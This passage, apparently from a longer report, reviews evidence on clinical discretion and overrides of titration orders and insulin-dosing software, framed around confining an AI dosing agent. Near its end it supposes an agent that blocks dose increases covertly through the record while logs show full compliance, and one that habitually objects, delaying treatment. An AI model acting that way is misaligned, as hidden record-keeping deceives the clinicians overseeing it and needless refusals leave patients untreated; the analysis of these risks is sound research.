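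Legal texts are good evidence of what regulators want. They are poor evidence of what nurses do at three in the morning.

### Titration orders in intensive care

The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits American hospitals, has tried to control the wording of plans much more closely. Its standards for titration orders concern drugs that run continuously into a vein, for example to maintain a patient's blood pressure or sedation. A nurse at the bedside changes the rate as the patient responds.

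Before the commission introduced these standards in 2017, an order could be very short. The poster for UC San Diego Health's *Medication Titration Research Survey* gives the example "Titrate dopamine to maintain SBP>90", where SBP is systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading. This order leaves the nurse to choose the steps, which makes it open delegation in Falcone and Castelfranchi's sense.

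The Joint Commission's *Medication Administration*, a page of guidance on the standards, lists what a prescriber must now include in an order: the drug, its route, the starting rate, the size of each rate change, how often the nurse may change the rate, the maximum rate and an objective endpoint. The endpoint may be in a separate order. The commission's reasons include making practice more consistent between nurses and keeping nurses out of dosing decisions that may conflict with their scope of practice.

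Its example order starts a drug at 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The nurse then raises the dose by 5 every five minutes until the patient reaches the desired response or a numeric target, up to a maximum of 60. A nurse following the order needs ten increases, or 50 minutes, to reach the maximum. That may be safe for one drug and patient but far too slow for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing.

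Even this order needs some interpretation. "Desired patient response" is vague, and the example target is a score of 3 on the Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale (RASS), which runs from +4 for a combative patient to −5 for one nobody can rouse. Taken literally, 3 means a very agitated patient who pulls at tubes, and no one gives a sedative to achieve that. The commission offers the order only as an illustration, and presumably a minus sign is missing. An experienced nurse would read the target as −3 without noticing the error, but a fixed program would aim for +3 unless its programmer had spotted the problem.

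### The nurses' survey

*Survey of nurses' experiences applying The Joint Commission's medication management titration standards* (Davidson, Doran and Petty, 2021) is the main evidence on how nurses responded to the standards. The survey was sent electronically to members of the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, and 781 nurses completed it. Seventy per cent said they had departed from titration orders to meet a patient's needs. A third said they could not comply with the orders, and 84% had asked for revised orders so that they could comply.

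Eighty per cent of the nurses surveyed believed that the standards delayed care, and 68% reported worse care because of the pressure to comply. Ninety-three per cent had felt some moral distress, which is what people feel when something prevents them from doing what they think is right. The mean score was about 5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

Those 70% were overriding their orders rather than using discretion, but many of them may have been doing exactly what they did before 2017. A nurse who doubles a step because the blood pressure is falling fast is using her discretion under the dopamine order but violating the commission's example order, even though her action and its effect on the patient are the same. The stricter wording narrowed the nurses' discretion without necessarily changing their behavior.

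The 70% is the share of nurses who had departed from an order at least once, not the rate of departures. Someone who did it once counts the same as someone who does it every night. If nurses each made 1,200 rate changes and departed from the order, at random, in one change out of every thousand, about 70% of them would have done it at least once. The survey result would therefore fit either a workforce that almost always follows its orders or one that often ignores them.

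Unhappy nurses may have been more likely to answer. The recruitment poster was not neutral, as it told nurses that surveyors had changed the standards "to be more restrictive". *Participate in the Medication Titration Survey*, Stewart's notice for a Milwaukee nurses' group, gave a target of 5,000 completed surveys, more than six times what the researchers obtained. Laura Chechel, who worked on a companion paper, later co-wrote an article in American Nurse urging nurses to make changing the guidelines a top priority. None of this makes the answers false, but the percentages probably don't describe critical care nurses in general. The harms are also the nurses' own impressions, which the survey did not compare with what happened to the patients.

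The companion paper, *Thematic Analysis of Nurses' Experiences With The Joint Commission's Medication Management Titration* (Davidson, Chechel et al., 2021), sorted 159 written comments by theme. The themes included delayed care, problematic orders, the burden of documentation and the falsification of records. Falsification matters to anyone using charts to measure departures from orders, because a nurse who raises the rate early and enters a time that fits the order will appear to have complied. The comments establish that nurses raised the problem, but not how common it is, since roughly four in five respondents wrote no comment.

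Inspection findings are a useful check on the survey because they don't depend on nurses volunteering to take part. Pharmacy Practice News (2022) reported on Joint Commission inspections of 1,355 institutions between January 2020 and September 2021. The most common failing, at 49%, was giving a drug in a way that did not match the prescriber's order, and complex titration orders were a common cause. The 49% seems to be a share of institutions, and a single mismatch may be enough for a hospital to fail, so the figure has the same weakness as the survey's 70%. Still, it suggests that the problems nurses reported are not limited to a few of them.

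### How the standards loosened

The commission revised the standards in 2020, and its guidance now gives hospitals more room than many nurses thought the 2017 version did. Unless state law or hospital policy forbids it, the guidance allows a titration order to contain a range for the starting rate, the step, the interval and the endpoint, but it does not list the maximum rate.

In June 2023, Vanderbilt University Medical Center used this freedom to let prescribers order a range of starting rates for certain infusions, so that the bedside nurse can pick the most suitable one for the patient (VUMC, *Initial rate ranges for titratable infusions*, 2023). The hospital also expected the rates nurses chart to match the orders more often. They very likely would, since it is easier to stay within a range than to hit a single number, but compliance could improve in this way without any nurse changing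 what she does.

When an order gives ranges, the possible rates spread further apart with each increase. Suppose an order allows a starting rate from 5 to 15 and steps from 2 to 10, with five minutes between steps. After two increases, nurses who all followed the order could be running the drug at anything from 9 to 35, whereas under the commission's example order they would all be at 20.

The Joint Commission has also eased the paperwork by allowing block charting, in which one entry covers a whole period, when a nurse has to change rates in quick succession. The entry must include the starting, ending and maximum rates, the times at which the block began and ended, and the physiological measurements behind the changes. The nurse still needs a valid order. But the minimum entry does not show each step, so a reviewer who sees that the rate went from 10 to 40 in half an hour can't tell whether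 the nurse took six steps of 5 or three of 10.

A larger reorganisation took effect in January 2026. Joint Commission's *Updated Accreditation Manual* (2025), a webinar on the changes, lists new numbers and locations for the medication standards and repeats the four federal conditions for standing orders. It does not mention titration orders, so it leaves open whether inspectors will still look for every element on the earlier list. The commission's *Requirement Revisions Related to NFPA Codes and CMS CoPs*, dated March 2026, still requires staff to give drugs in accordance with the law, the responsible practitioner's orders and accepted standards of practice, but this requirement is of little help to a nurse whose order conflicts with accepted practice.

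### Watching people use protocols

Surveys and inspections show that staff depart from orders, but provide little detail about how. Sociologists have studied this by observing staff at work. Stefan Timmermans and Marc Berg, in *Standardization in Action* (1997), examined protocols for resuscitation and for cancer treatment. They found that staff kept a protocol working by adjusting it to the patients, colleagues and equipment they had. They called this "local universality", meaning that a standard can hold in many places only because people in each place adapt it. In *Problems and Promises of the Protocol* (1997), Berg argued that protocols can coordinate the work of many people, but depend on the skill of those who use them. Spelling out every step may therefore make a protocol less useful.

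This goes further than Hart's point about open texture. Much of the work that Timmermans and Berg describe is getting the situation into a state where the protocol can apply. The sample insulin rule, for example, requires three fasting readings every three days. If a patient's meter battery dies on the second morning, someone has to decide whether to accept two readings or wait a day. A nurse might make this decision so routinely that she would never report it as a departure from the protocol.

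Ethnography is good for finding work of this kind, since people often leave it out when they describe their jobs. It is much worse for estimating how often such work happens, because an observer follows a few teams and writes about the episodes that seem revealing. An hour in which everyone follows the protocol gives her little to write about. She also usually can't tell whether an adjustment helped the patient, because she doesn't see what would have happened without it.

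*Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* reports a study in which observers at several hospitals compared running infusions with their prescriptions. Of roughly 2,000 infusions, 152 (7.6%) were running at a different rate from the one prescribed. In a large proportion of these, either someone had changed the order without documenting it properly, or staff had titrated the infusion to the patient's needs without a prescription to do so. The researchers classed about half of the 152 as errors and the rest as discrepancies, and rated 12 at the highest severity they found among rate errors.

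That figure has a known denominator, but it covers infusions of all kinds, most of which probably had a fixed rate, so it can't be compared directly with the nurses' 70%. It also combines quite different kinds of behaviour. In one case, a doctor had prescribed a litre of fluid over 24 hours, or about 42 millilitres an hour. After 27 hours the bag was still not empty, and the observers found it running at 500 millilitres an hour. Someone had tried to make up for the delay, but probably not in a way the prescriber would have wanted.

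### Reading questions from a screen

Telephone triage is the closest human counterpart to an agent that interviews patients and passes their answers to a fixed program. After a caller describes a problem, a nurse or call handler asks questions from a screen and enters the answers. The software then recommends what the caller should do, such as go to an emergency department or stay at home.

David Greatbatch and colleagues studied this arrangement at NHS Direct, a British telephone service, in *Telephone triage, expert systems and clinical expertise* (2005). Managers had introduced the software partly to make the nurses' advice more uniform. The researchers found that nurses used it in different ways and prioritized their own expertise. The program applied the same logic to every caller, but a nurse could rephrase its questions instead of reading them out, and her wording affected the answers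 she entered.

An insulin agent has the same freedom when it asks about symptoms, since the sample rule does not specify the wording of the question.

Rewording a protocol's questions can also make the record more accurate. A caller who does not understand "Are you experiencing palpitations?" may say no, and a nurse will get a better answer by asking whether the caller's heart is racing. *Telehealth/Telenursing For Registered Nurses* (2022), a statement by Washington State's nursing regulator, the Nursing Care Quality Assurance Commission, treats this skill as part of the job. It describes telephone nurses as using the full nursing process to gather data and make assessments, and protocols as tools for carrying out treatment plans. If a manager required every nurse to read from the screen word for word, the questions would be more uniform, but callers might answer less accurately.

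Later research in England only partly supports the reasonable expectation that people without the clinical training of NHS Direct's nurses would improvise less. Catherine Pope and colleagues, in *Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care* (2013), observed call handlers using the same software in an ambulance service, an out-of-hours doctors' service and a new line for urgent care. Each service used it in its own way, and staff had to make a continuing effort to keep it in routine use. The services had different callers and did different work, however, so some of the variation may have been quite appropriate.

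Neither study can show how often a choice of words changes the advice a caller receives. A different answer matters only if it sends the program down another branch, and many answers don't. Finding the rate would require a second interviewer to question the same callers independently, or at least a second person to listen to the recordings and make her own entries. To find out whether callers were harmed, researchers would then have to follow up and learn what had been wrong with them.

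### Whether loose wording is to blame

A defender of confinement could accept all of this and argue that nurses use discretion because doctors leave things out of their orders. On this view, a complete order would leave nothing to decide, and an AI agent with a complete plan would be properly confined.

Maum (2022), in *Medication titration*, describes an order that gave a starting rate and a maximum but omitted the size and frequency of dose adjustments. Each nurse who looked after the patient had to decide both, and their choices might differ. Maum regards these decisions as outside a nurse's scope of practice, and the remedy is plainly to specify the size and frequency in the order. Such gaps were not rare. In the inspections that Pharmacy Practice News reported, 15% of institutions had no written policy on the minimum elements of a medication order.

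But the nurses in the survey mostly complained about orders that were too tight. Filling in the missing numbers removes the choice of step, and it also creates new cases in which the prescribed step looks wrong to the nurse at the bedside. She can then follow the order anyway, override it or ask for a new one. The 84% who requested revised orders chose the last option, a form of escalation that may account for part of the delay many of them described. Loose wording therefore explains much of nurses' discretion over rates, but it can't explain why they departed from precise orders.

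It doesn't explain variation in the data either. Maum also reports that critical care nurses recorded RASS scores inconsistently, with one nurse perhaps charting a score every hour and another every four or five hours. Suppose both have the same complete order and adjust a sedative only after charting a score. In a twelve-hour shift, the first has about twelve chances to change the dose, and the second has two or three. The prescriber could help by scheduling the scores, but each score would still depend on how the nurse assesses the patient.

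To test the reply properly, researchers would give the same staff a loose order and then a precise one for similar patients, and compare both the doses and the overrides. The survey cannot replace this test, because the nurses were recalling a change that many of them already resented. Trials of nurse-managed protocols usually measure whether patients do better than under ordinary care, which is a separate question.

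The intensive care evidence also applies only partly to insulin. A fixed program can enforce its interval, so an agent that depends on it cannot take a step early, as a nurse can. It would have to wait, escalate or alter the record. Whether that makes patients safer depends on how many of the nurses' overrides were good decisions, which nobody in these studies measured. Time pressure is the other big difference. When blood pressure is falling and the order allows one step every five minutes, a call to the doctor can use up the whole interval. With the sample rule's three-day interval, an agent that is unsure about an increase can usually hold the dose and wait for the clinician to answer. Suspected low blood sugar is more urgent, and the agent's position would then be closer to that of the intensive care nurse.

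## Logs of overrides and deviations from computerised protocols

A computer that issues instructions at the bedside can also log whether the nurse or doctor followed each one. Researchers can use these logs to calculate what share of instructions staff overrode, which they could not learn from the survey of intensive care nurses. Some of the logs come from hospitals where the protocol's designers had tried hard to leave staff nothing to decide.

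### Adequately explicit protocols

Alan Morris, a doctor at the University of Utah, and colleagues at LDS Hospital make the strongest case that a protocol can remove discretion. The hospital has used computer protocols for ventilators since 1987. In a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *The Learning Healthcare System* (2007), Morris calls a protocol "adequately explicit" if it can lead different clinicians to the same decision when they have the same clinical information. A published method for ventilating newborns fails this test because it told staff to use "aggressive weaning" (reducing the ventilator's support quickly) if blood gases stayed in range, and clinicians will disagree about what is aggressive.

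Morris's own example concerns PEEP, the pressure that a ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath. Staff lower PEEP by 1 centimetre of water if the oxygen pressure in the patient's blood has not fallen by 10 or more since the last sample, the two samples are between ten minutes and two hours apart, the patient is breathing more than 80% oxygen, and PEEP is above 15. For example, if a patient on 85% oxygen has a PEEP of 16 and her oxygen pressure falls from 70 to 65 in forty minutes, staff lower her PEEP to 15. If the second sample came after three hours, this rule would not apply and the designers would need another one.

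Designers find such gaps by having many people use the protocol. Clinicians at more than 14 American and Canadian sites developed and refined eProtocol-insulin, the group's program for giving intravenous insulin. Morris thinks clinicians can apply even a word like "restlessness" more consistently if designers list the observations a clinician would use to recognise it. Designers could also list the "symptoms of hypoglycaemia" in the sample rule, though by Hart's argument some doubtful cases would remain.

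Many clinicians worry that computerised protocols produce cookbook medicine. *Computerized protocols and bedside decision support*, which describes the LDS Hospital work, accepts that some tools do this because they follow a timetable. The ventilator protocols follow the patient's data instead, so two patients under identical rules get different treatment if only one responds to PEEP. This is a good answer to the worry for any difference between patients that the computer has on record.

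Morris doesn't believe there is a point at which a protocol becomes explicit enough. As a working standard, he asks that clinicians accept and carry out at least 90% of its instructions. Two doctors could both meet this standard and still act differently on a fifth of the instructions, if each declined a different tenth. A high acceptance rate also doesn't show that the protocol constrained anybody in Schauer's sense, since the doctors might have chosen the same doses without it.

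Morris describes a comparison that is better evidence of constraint. Hospitals aiming for a blood glucose of 80 to 110 mg/dL used a simple guideline, a paper protocol or the computer program eProtocol-insulin, and their patients' glucose levels were distributed quite differently. After all the sites adopted the program, the distributions became almost identical, even between hospitals in the United States and Asia. The comparison concerns glucose rather than doses, and Morris's group was testing its own program, but the results suggest that staff had been filling gaps in the looser instructions in their own ways.

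Morris, Stagg and colleagues (2021) later extended the argument to medicine more generally in *Enabling a learning healthcare system with automated computer protocols*. They propose eActions, computer protocols for treatment decisions that have credible evidence on outcomes, and claim that different clinicians will act consistently when they have the same patient input data. In intensive care, instruments supply much of that data. Morris had already suggested in 2007 that such protocols would suit insulin titration at home, because it needs only a few pieces of information. But an agent that interviews the patient produces some of that information itself, so even a perfectly explicit protocol would leave it discretion in data collection.

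### How many instructions staff declined

A randomised trial with 200 patients at ten American centres tested the ventilator protocols. In *Efficacy of computerized decision support for mechanical ventilation*, East, Heermann and colleagues (1999) report that staff followed 94% of 38,546 instructions. They did not follow the other 6%, about 2,300 instructions, or one for every 14 hours of use. In *A replicable method for blood glucose control in critically ill patients*, Morris, Orme and colleagues (2008) found that clinicians complied with 91 to 98% of eProtocol-insulin's instructions. When several hospitals in Utah's Intermountain group used eProtocol-insulin in ordinary care, staff accepted more than 90% of its instructions, over more than 100,000 glucose measurements.

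*Performance of an Electronic Decision Support System as a Therapeutic Intervention* (Hirshberg, Alexander and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed account of overrides. The study examined CHECKS, a program that 32 children's intensive care units used in a trial of blood glucose control. Staff entered readings from a glucose sensor or a bedside meter, and CHECKS calculated an insulin infusion rate or a rescue dose of sugar. The nurse or doctor could accept the instruction, or override it and choose a reason from a menu.

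Two European studies also counted overrides of insulin software. *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* reports the LOGIC-2 trial, which included hospitals in Leuven and Amsterdam. *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control* reports a small pilot.

| Study | Treatment | Amount logged | Share overridden or not followed |
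|---|---|---|---|
| East and colleagues | Ventilation | 38,546 instructions | 6% |
| Hirshberg and colleagues | Insulin, children | 100,998 instructions | 1.7% |
| LOGIC-2 trial | Insulin | About 21,000 glucose measurements | 1.85% |
| STAR-Liège pilot | Insulin | 194 instructions | 12% |

The 12% comes from only 23 overrides, and a single patient accounted for at least six of them. The pilot is more useful for showing how an override differs from discretion. The program once offered a nurse a choice of 4.5 units an hour for two hours or 4 units an hour for three. Either would have complied with the protocol, so the choice between them was hers. She gave 3 units an hour for two hours, which was an override. If she had picked one of the two options, her choice would not have appeared in a log of overrides.

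The rate would probably be higher than 1.7% in everyday use. Nurses in the CHECKS trial watched training videos and took competency tests, and the system automatically alerted the lead investigators to deviations as they happened. Seventeen of the 30 units let nurses act without a doctor's confirmation, which made no clinically meaningful difference to compliance.

Acceptance can also be far lower. *Intensive Insulin Therapy in Intensive Care*, a review, mentions a nurse-run insulin protocol in which staff followed only about half of the orders.

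### Why they declined

Overrides of CHECKS were concentrated in a few children, which the overall rate does not show. Thirty of the 658 children (5%) accounted for 731 of the 1,765 overrides. Nurses and doctors overrode more than one instruction in five for these children and about one in a hundred for the rest.

The menu of reasons did little to explain this, because staff chose "Other" for 63% of overrides and rarely wrote a comment. Hirshberg and colleagues therefore had three clinicians review each of the 731 overrides and assign every cause that seemed to apply. The reviewers attributed 307 overrides to fear of hypoglycaemia, 50 to actual hypoglycaemia, 94 to a problem with the algorithm, 37 to a misunderstood instruction or difficulty with the interface, and 13 to a keystroke error.

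The paper attributes 89% of the reviewed overrides to the user and 29% to something about the patient (an override could have several causes). The 89% includes overrides for which the reviewers thought the clinician had reasonable grounds, so it isn't a rate of bad decisions. The reviewers labelled 513 overrides reasonable and 299 unreasonable. These add up to 812, so at least 81 overrides must have had both labels. Either the reviewers disagreed or they thought the same person had acted on a mixture of good and bad reasons. They had the chart and weren't caring for a sick child at the time, but they still couldn't always tell justified overrides from unjustified ones.

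Some staff may have objected to the glucose target rather than to a particular dose. The trial randomly assigned each child to a target of 80 to 110 or 150 to 180 mg/dL. Of the 30 children with many overrides, 80% had the lower target, compared with 48% of the others. Staff were especially likely to override instructions for these 30 when glucose was between 110 and 149, levels that Hirshberg and colleagues call clinically acceptable. A nurse whose patient was at 125 may have thought that level was good enough.

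The trial's main result gave that nurse some support, since the lower target led to more hypoglycaemia than the higher one and had no advantage. Many of the overrides that the reviewers attributed to fear may have had no basis in the individual child's chart, but worrying about the target was reasonable.

### Slips, workarounds and justified departures

The International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common standards for drug trials, defines a protocol deviation as any departure from a trial's design or procedures. It calls a deviation important if it may significantly affect the reliability of the data or the participants' rights, safety or well-being. A trial protocol covers visits and tests as well as treatment, so a late blood sample is also a deviation. Because the definition does not depend on why someone departed from the protocol, a count of deviations can include both arithmetic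 mistakes and careful clinical decisions.

Arithmetic mistakes can account for a large share of deviations when staff work from a paper protocol. Lee and colleagues at the University of Maryland Medical Center had 51 nurses work out insulin doses for seven simulated patients each, using both a paper protocol and a computer version. According to MDedge's *Automated insulin protocol reduces errors, saves time*, the nurses made 82 dosing errors in 357 answers on paper and 4 in 357 with the computer. One nurse apparently made all four. A hospital that switched to the computer version could therefore see far fewer deviations without reducing its staff's discretion.

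When electronic records represent a protocol too rigidly, a count of deviations partly measures how well staff have learned to meet the software's requirements. *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care* found this kind of rigidity in a hospital's electronic version of a protocol for taking patients off ventilators. Clinicians who had complied had to adjust what they did, or take extra steps, to get credit for it in the record.

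Staff can also bypass a program without overriding it. *Electronic Glycemic Management Systems Versus Conventional Insulin Infusion Protocols in Diabetic Ketoacidosis*, a review of insulin software for a dangerous complication of diabetes, warns that patients in one study may have received extra one-time doses ordered outside the program. A clinician who accepted every instruction and then ordered an extra dose would still have a 100% acceptance rate. The review found no adherence rate in several studies. In the LOGIC-2 trial, staff went more than eight hours without using the software for 80 of 777 patients, and doses given without the program can't appear among its overrides.

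Reviewers can try to separate justified departures from the rest, but the result depends heavily on their standard. The LOGIC-2 trial had 240 minor and 147 major overrides, and its investigators considered only 14 of the major ones (9.5%) justified. The CHECKS reviewers saw reasonable grounds in 70% of the overrides they examined. Differences in the nurses' judgement probably don't explain the whole gap. "Reasonable" is an easier standard to meet than "justified", and the CHECKS review covered only the children whose staff had overridden the program most.

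### Whether overriding helped patients

Some results for the 30 children in the CHECKS trial seem to count against overriding. Their glucose was within the target range 53% of the time, compared with 75% for the other children, and typically took 5.5 hours to reach that range instead of 2.5. Nine of the 30 (30%) had at least one episode of hypoglycaemia, compared with 16% of the other children, although a difference that size could be due to chance. But average glucose was nearly the same in the two groups, and clinical outcomes did not differ significantly.

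But Hirshberg and colleagues compared groups of children rather than individual decisions. The 30 were younger, more of them were already on insulin when they joined the trial, and most had the lower target, which leaves less room above hypoglycaemia. Staff may override more when a child's glucose is hard to control, so the overrides may not have caused the poor control. Time in the target range is also a biased measure of overrides by staff who disagree with the target. A nurse who leaves a child at 125 because she considers 110 too risky fails by this measure even if she is right. To learn what effect overrides have, researchers would need to compare outcomes after overridden instructions with outcomes after similar instructions that staff accepted.

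The same difficulty arises with the protocol whose orders staff followed only half the time. Doctors first managed insulin without a specific target, then nurses took over with a moderate target and later a strict one. Average daily glucose fell from 190 to 163 and then to 131 mg/dL, while severe hypoglycaemia stayed between 1.1% and 3.4%. Full compliance might have lowered glucose further or caused more hypoglycaemia.

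Morris's work gives some reason to trust the computerised protocols over clinicians' own judgment. In the Institute of Medicine chapter, he reports that the ventilator protocols performed better than clinicians who applied the same goals and general rules unaided. East and colleagues found less organ dysfunction in patients whose care followed the protocols, but no difference in survival. However, that trial compared the protocols with other care, so it can't show whether the 6% of instructions that staff declined were good.

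*Nurse-led implementation of an insulin-infusion protocol in a general intensive care unit* describes an algorithm whose introduction led to episodes of hypoglycaemia. In response, the unit encouraged nurses to measure glucose more often and to compare the algorithm with their own assessment, making the algorithm "guiding" rather than "binding". This is an imperfect example of confinement causing harm, because nurses already had discretion before the change. The original algorithm contained subjective language and never fixed the exact dose.

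### Letting an executor refuse

The main argument against strict confinement is that an executor that can't override orders has to carry out the bad ones along with the good. Nursing rules in Texas and Oregon reflect this argument. Its strength for an AI agent depends on how many dangerous instructions the agent would catch and how many safe ones it would block.

If one instruction in 1,000 is dangerous, and the executor recognises 80% of those but also objects to 2% of the safe ones, then out of 100,000 instructions it will stop 80 dangerous ones and about 2,000 safe ones. That is about 25 needless objections for each useful one, which might be acceptable if an objection only leads to a phone call, but not if it leaves a patient without insulin.

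The logs supply only some of the numbers for such a calculation. In the LOGIC-2 trial, staff made about one justified major override for every 1,500 glucose measurements, and two of these 14 overrides were to avoid hypoglycaemia. This could mean that the software rarely gave a dangerous instruction, or that staff rarely noticed when it did. The published reviews covered the overrides but not the instructions staff accepted, so the figures omit any dangerous instructions that staff followed. Researchers could fill this gap by having clinicians judge a random sample of instructions without knowing which ones staff had followed.

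Refusing an instruction is also a smaller power than overriding it. Staff in these studies usually replaced the program's dose with their own, but a clinician could let an agent stop and ask without letting it choose another dose. Under the sample insulin rule, the clinician might let the agent refuse dose increases but not cuts, because delaying a cut after a low glucose reading is riskier than delaying an increase.

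Human overrides are also often cautious. In the STAR-Liège pilot, 15 of the 23 overrides lowered the insulin rate. Among the 30 children in the CHECKS study, when glucose was 200 or more, staff gave less insulin than recommended 24% of the time and more 7% of the time.

An agent that is habitually cautious can delay treatment. If it blocked a quarter of the increases under the sample rule, and the clinician never replied before the next one was due, a patient who needed 20 more units would wait about 40 days for them instead of 30.

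An agent would also have different information from a nurse. The nurses in these studies could see the patient, and something about the patient contributed to 29% of the overrides that the CHECKS reviewers examined. An agent talking to someone at home could learn that she is having an operation tomorrow, but it would miss the pallor or confusion that a nurse in the room would notice.

An agent forbidden to refuse a dose increase could still block it through what it writes in the record, and the log would show that it had followed every instruction. If the agent refused openly, the clinician would see the objection and could overrule it.

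## Errors in dosing software and in the data entered

A log of overrides shows whether staff followed a dosing program's instructions, but a nurse who follows every instruction can still give the wrong dose if the program has a bad formula or somebody typed in the wrong glucose reading. These errors are weak evidence about discretion, since whoever carried out the instructions may have had nothing to decide. An evaluator therefore needs to sort wrong doses by cause before using them to judge how much discretion an agent had.

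### Four causes of a wrong dose

Suppose a patient takes 20 units under the sample insulin rule, and her last three fasting readings were 128, 124 and 116. Their mean is about 123, within the goal of 80 to 130, so her dose should stay at 20 units.

| Failure | Example | Resulting dose |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | The clinician copies a threshold of 110 from another patient's plan | 22 units |
| Right rule, wrongly coded | The programmer reverses a comparison, so a mean below 130 adds 2 units | 22 units |
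| Right rule, wrong data | A nurse types 161 instead of 116, which raises the mean to about 138 | 22 units |
| Right rule, used outside its conditions | The patient is vomiting and can't eat | 20 units, which may now be too much |

The wrong threshold is the clinician's mistake, and an executor could avoid it only by overriding the plan. The reversed comparison is also an error, unlike the programmer's decision about a mean of 76, which the rule left open. Typing 161 is an error because no compliant executor could enter it, but deciding whether a reading taken after a few grapes counts as fasting requires discretion.

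The vomiting patient is the hardest case to classify. If the plan requires the executor to call the clinician when a patient can't eat, carrying on is a deviation. If the plan doesn't cover this, the executor has to recognise that the case is unusual and decide what to do.

### An audit of 46 calculators

In *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues (2015) tested the 46 English-language calculators for rapid-acting insulin that they found in the British app stores in August 2013, counting an app twice if it existed for both iPhone and Android. The apps calculate mealtime doses, and none adjusted basal insulin.

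Most of them divided the carbohydrate in the meal by the grams one unit covers, then corrected for the patient's current glucose. Suppose one unit covers 10 grams or lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL, and the target is 120. A meal of 60 grams needs 6 units. If the patient's glucose is 180 before the meal, the correction adds 2 units and the dose is 8. If it is 60, the correction subtracts 2 and the dose is 4.

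Thirty-one of the 46 apps (67%) could show a wrong or inappropriate dose even when the user had entered everything correctly. Forty-two might accept an implausible number, such as a negative value, because they did not check every number entered, and 24 of those checked none. Twenty-seven would calculate a dose even if a value was missing. Only one app had no faults by the researchers' criteria.

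Thirteen apps treated a missing glucose reading as zero. In the example above, that produces a correction of −4 and a dose of 2 units, when the meal alone calls for 6. Six apps failed to reduce a meal dose when glucose was below the target, so the patient at 60 would get 6 units instead of 4. Huckvale and colleagues class both faults as violations of the clinical model, which is close to what the table calls a wrong rule. But one app would also give 6 units instead of 4 because its code ignored the negative corrections included in its own stated formula.

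The two failures produce the same dose, so an outsider needs the formula to tell them apart. Huckvale and colleagues could obtain the formula for only 21 of the 46 apps. Of those 21, 18 calculated what their formula required when the inputs were complete and within range, but 19 could show an inappropriate dose in some circumstances. The arithmetic was seldom the problem, and developers had more trouble with other parts of the apps, such as handling blank fields. Of the 19 apps with a button for recalculating, 14 left the old dose on the screen after the user changed an entry.

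Some apps became dangerous when used in another country. American apps expected the number of grams that one unit covers, while five of the six German apps expected the number of units per gram. A factor of 10 grams per unit is the same as 0.1 units per gram. If a patient with that factor types 10 into an app that multiplies, a 60-gram meal gives 600 units instead of 6. Typing 0.1 into an app that divides also gives 600. Both formulas are correct, but each depends on users knowing the local convention. Most people would notice a dose of 600 units, but only two of the apps set any maximum.

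The audit counted faulty apps rather than wrong doses. It used simulated inputs and could not show that anyone came to harm. The apps have also changed since then, but when Huckvale and colleagues rechecked the stores in October 2014, developers had updated 18 of them and fixed only one known fault.

Later evidence is more limited. In *Popular Diabetes Apps and the Impact of Diabetes App Use*, a survey on social media, 29 of 120 people with type 1 diabetes who calculated doses with an app said that it had given wrong results. Users may blame an app for their own typing mistakes, and they can't report errors they didn't notice. According to *Glycaemic control apps for diabetes*, an Australian article, the national regulator independently assessed glucose meters with built-in dose calculators, but it didn't have to do even a basic assessment before registering an app that did the same job.

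### Copying a number from a meter

Even a sound dosing program needs correct data. In two intensive care units at one teaching hospital, staff read glucose values off a meter and typed them into a program that calculated insulin doses. Over 38 months, about 10,000 of the 189,499 entries (5.3%) did not match the meter. These errors triggered 93 false alerts for nurses to call a physician and suppressed 170 genuine ones.

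On average, the mismatches hardly changed the dose. But when a mismatch came before hypoglycaemia, the median dose was 3.5 units, compared with the 2.7 units the meter's values would have given. When a mismatch came before high glucose, the median dose was 3.3 units when it should have been 4.7. This pattern fits errors in both directions that roughly cancel out across the hospital but not for the individual patient.

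A mismatch may be deliberate rather than a slip. A nurse who distrusts a reading might enter the result of a second test, and one who wants to give less insulin might enter a lower value. Comparing the entries with the meter would detect all of these mismatches but wouldn't show the reason for each.

In *Transcription Errors of Blood Glucose Values and Insulin Errors*, Sowan (2019) traced such errors through to the insulin dose in an American surgical trauma unit. A technician measured glucose and wrote the value in a paper log, and a nurse then entered it in the electronic record. Among 5,049 tests on 234 patients, 2.2% of values in the paper log and 8.1% in the nurses' flow sheet were wrong. Most of the errors were small, and the middle half of those in the flow sheet ranged from 3 mg/dL too low to 4 mg/dL too high.

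Only about one flow-sheet error in ten led to a wrong insulin dose, and those doses ranged from 10 units too low to 3 units too high. Including the paper log, there were 30 wrong doses, affecting 25 patients. Most small errors did not change the dose because the protocol gives the same dose for a range of readings. Most would not change it under the sample rule either, since an error of 4 mg/dL in one reading shifts the mean of three by little more than 1 mg/dL.

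Sowan also found that missing values were more common than wrong ones, and that 41% of tests never reached the flow sheet. The meters uploaded their readings automatically once a technician docked them, but this took eight hours on average and as long as 56, and even an accurate reading can't guide the next dose if it arrives eight hours late.

Error rates vary a lot between settings. *Measuring the rate of manual transcription error in outpatient point-of-care testing* cites rates of 3.2% for bedside glucose tests in a hospital and 10.2% for immunisation records in a children's clinic.

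Dosing software reduces calculation errors more than data-entry errors. *Impact of errors in paper-based and computerized diabetes management with decision support* (2016) compared 37 hospital patients whose nurses used a paper insulin protocol with 42 whose nurses used a tablet. Staff working on paper got 11.1% of the dose calculations wrong, while the tablet eliminated calculation errors. Staff still typed glucose values into the tablet by hand, and 4.0% of those values were wrong, compared with 4.9% on paper.

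### A misleading display

The person copying a number may also be looking at the wrong number. American Nurse describes a patient whose meter repeatedly seemed to show dangerously high glucose. Her nurse gave insulin, which was the right response to what the screen seemed to show, but the patient fell into a coma and needed several doses of glucose. The hospital suspended the nurse. Engineers later found that a pop-up message about values over 600 had covered the actual reading. Another nurse in the same health system had made the same apparent mistake a few days earlier, so carelessness is a poor explanation.

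### A lost decimal point

The Omnipod 5 is an insulin pump that patients can control from a phone. The FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* explains that in 2023 the app ignored a decimal point typed as the first character of a dose. A user who typed ".2" to get 0.2 units would see 2 units, and one who typed ".20" could see 20. If the user confirmed the displayed dose, the pump delivered it.

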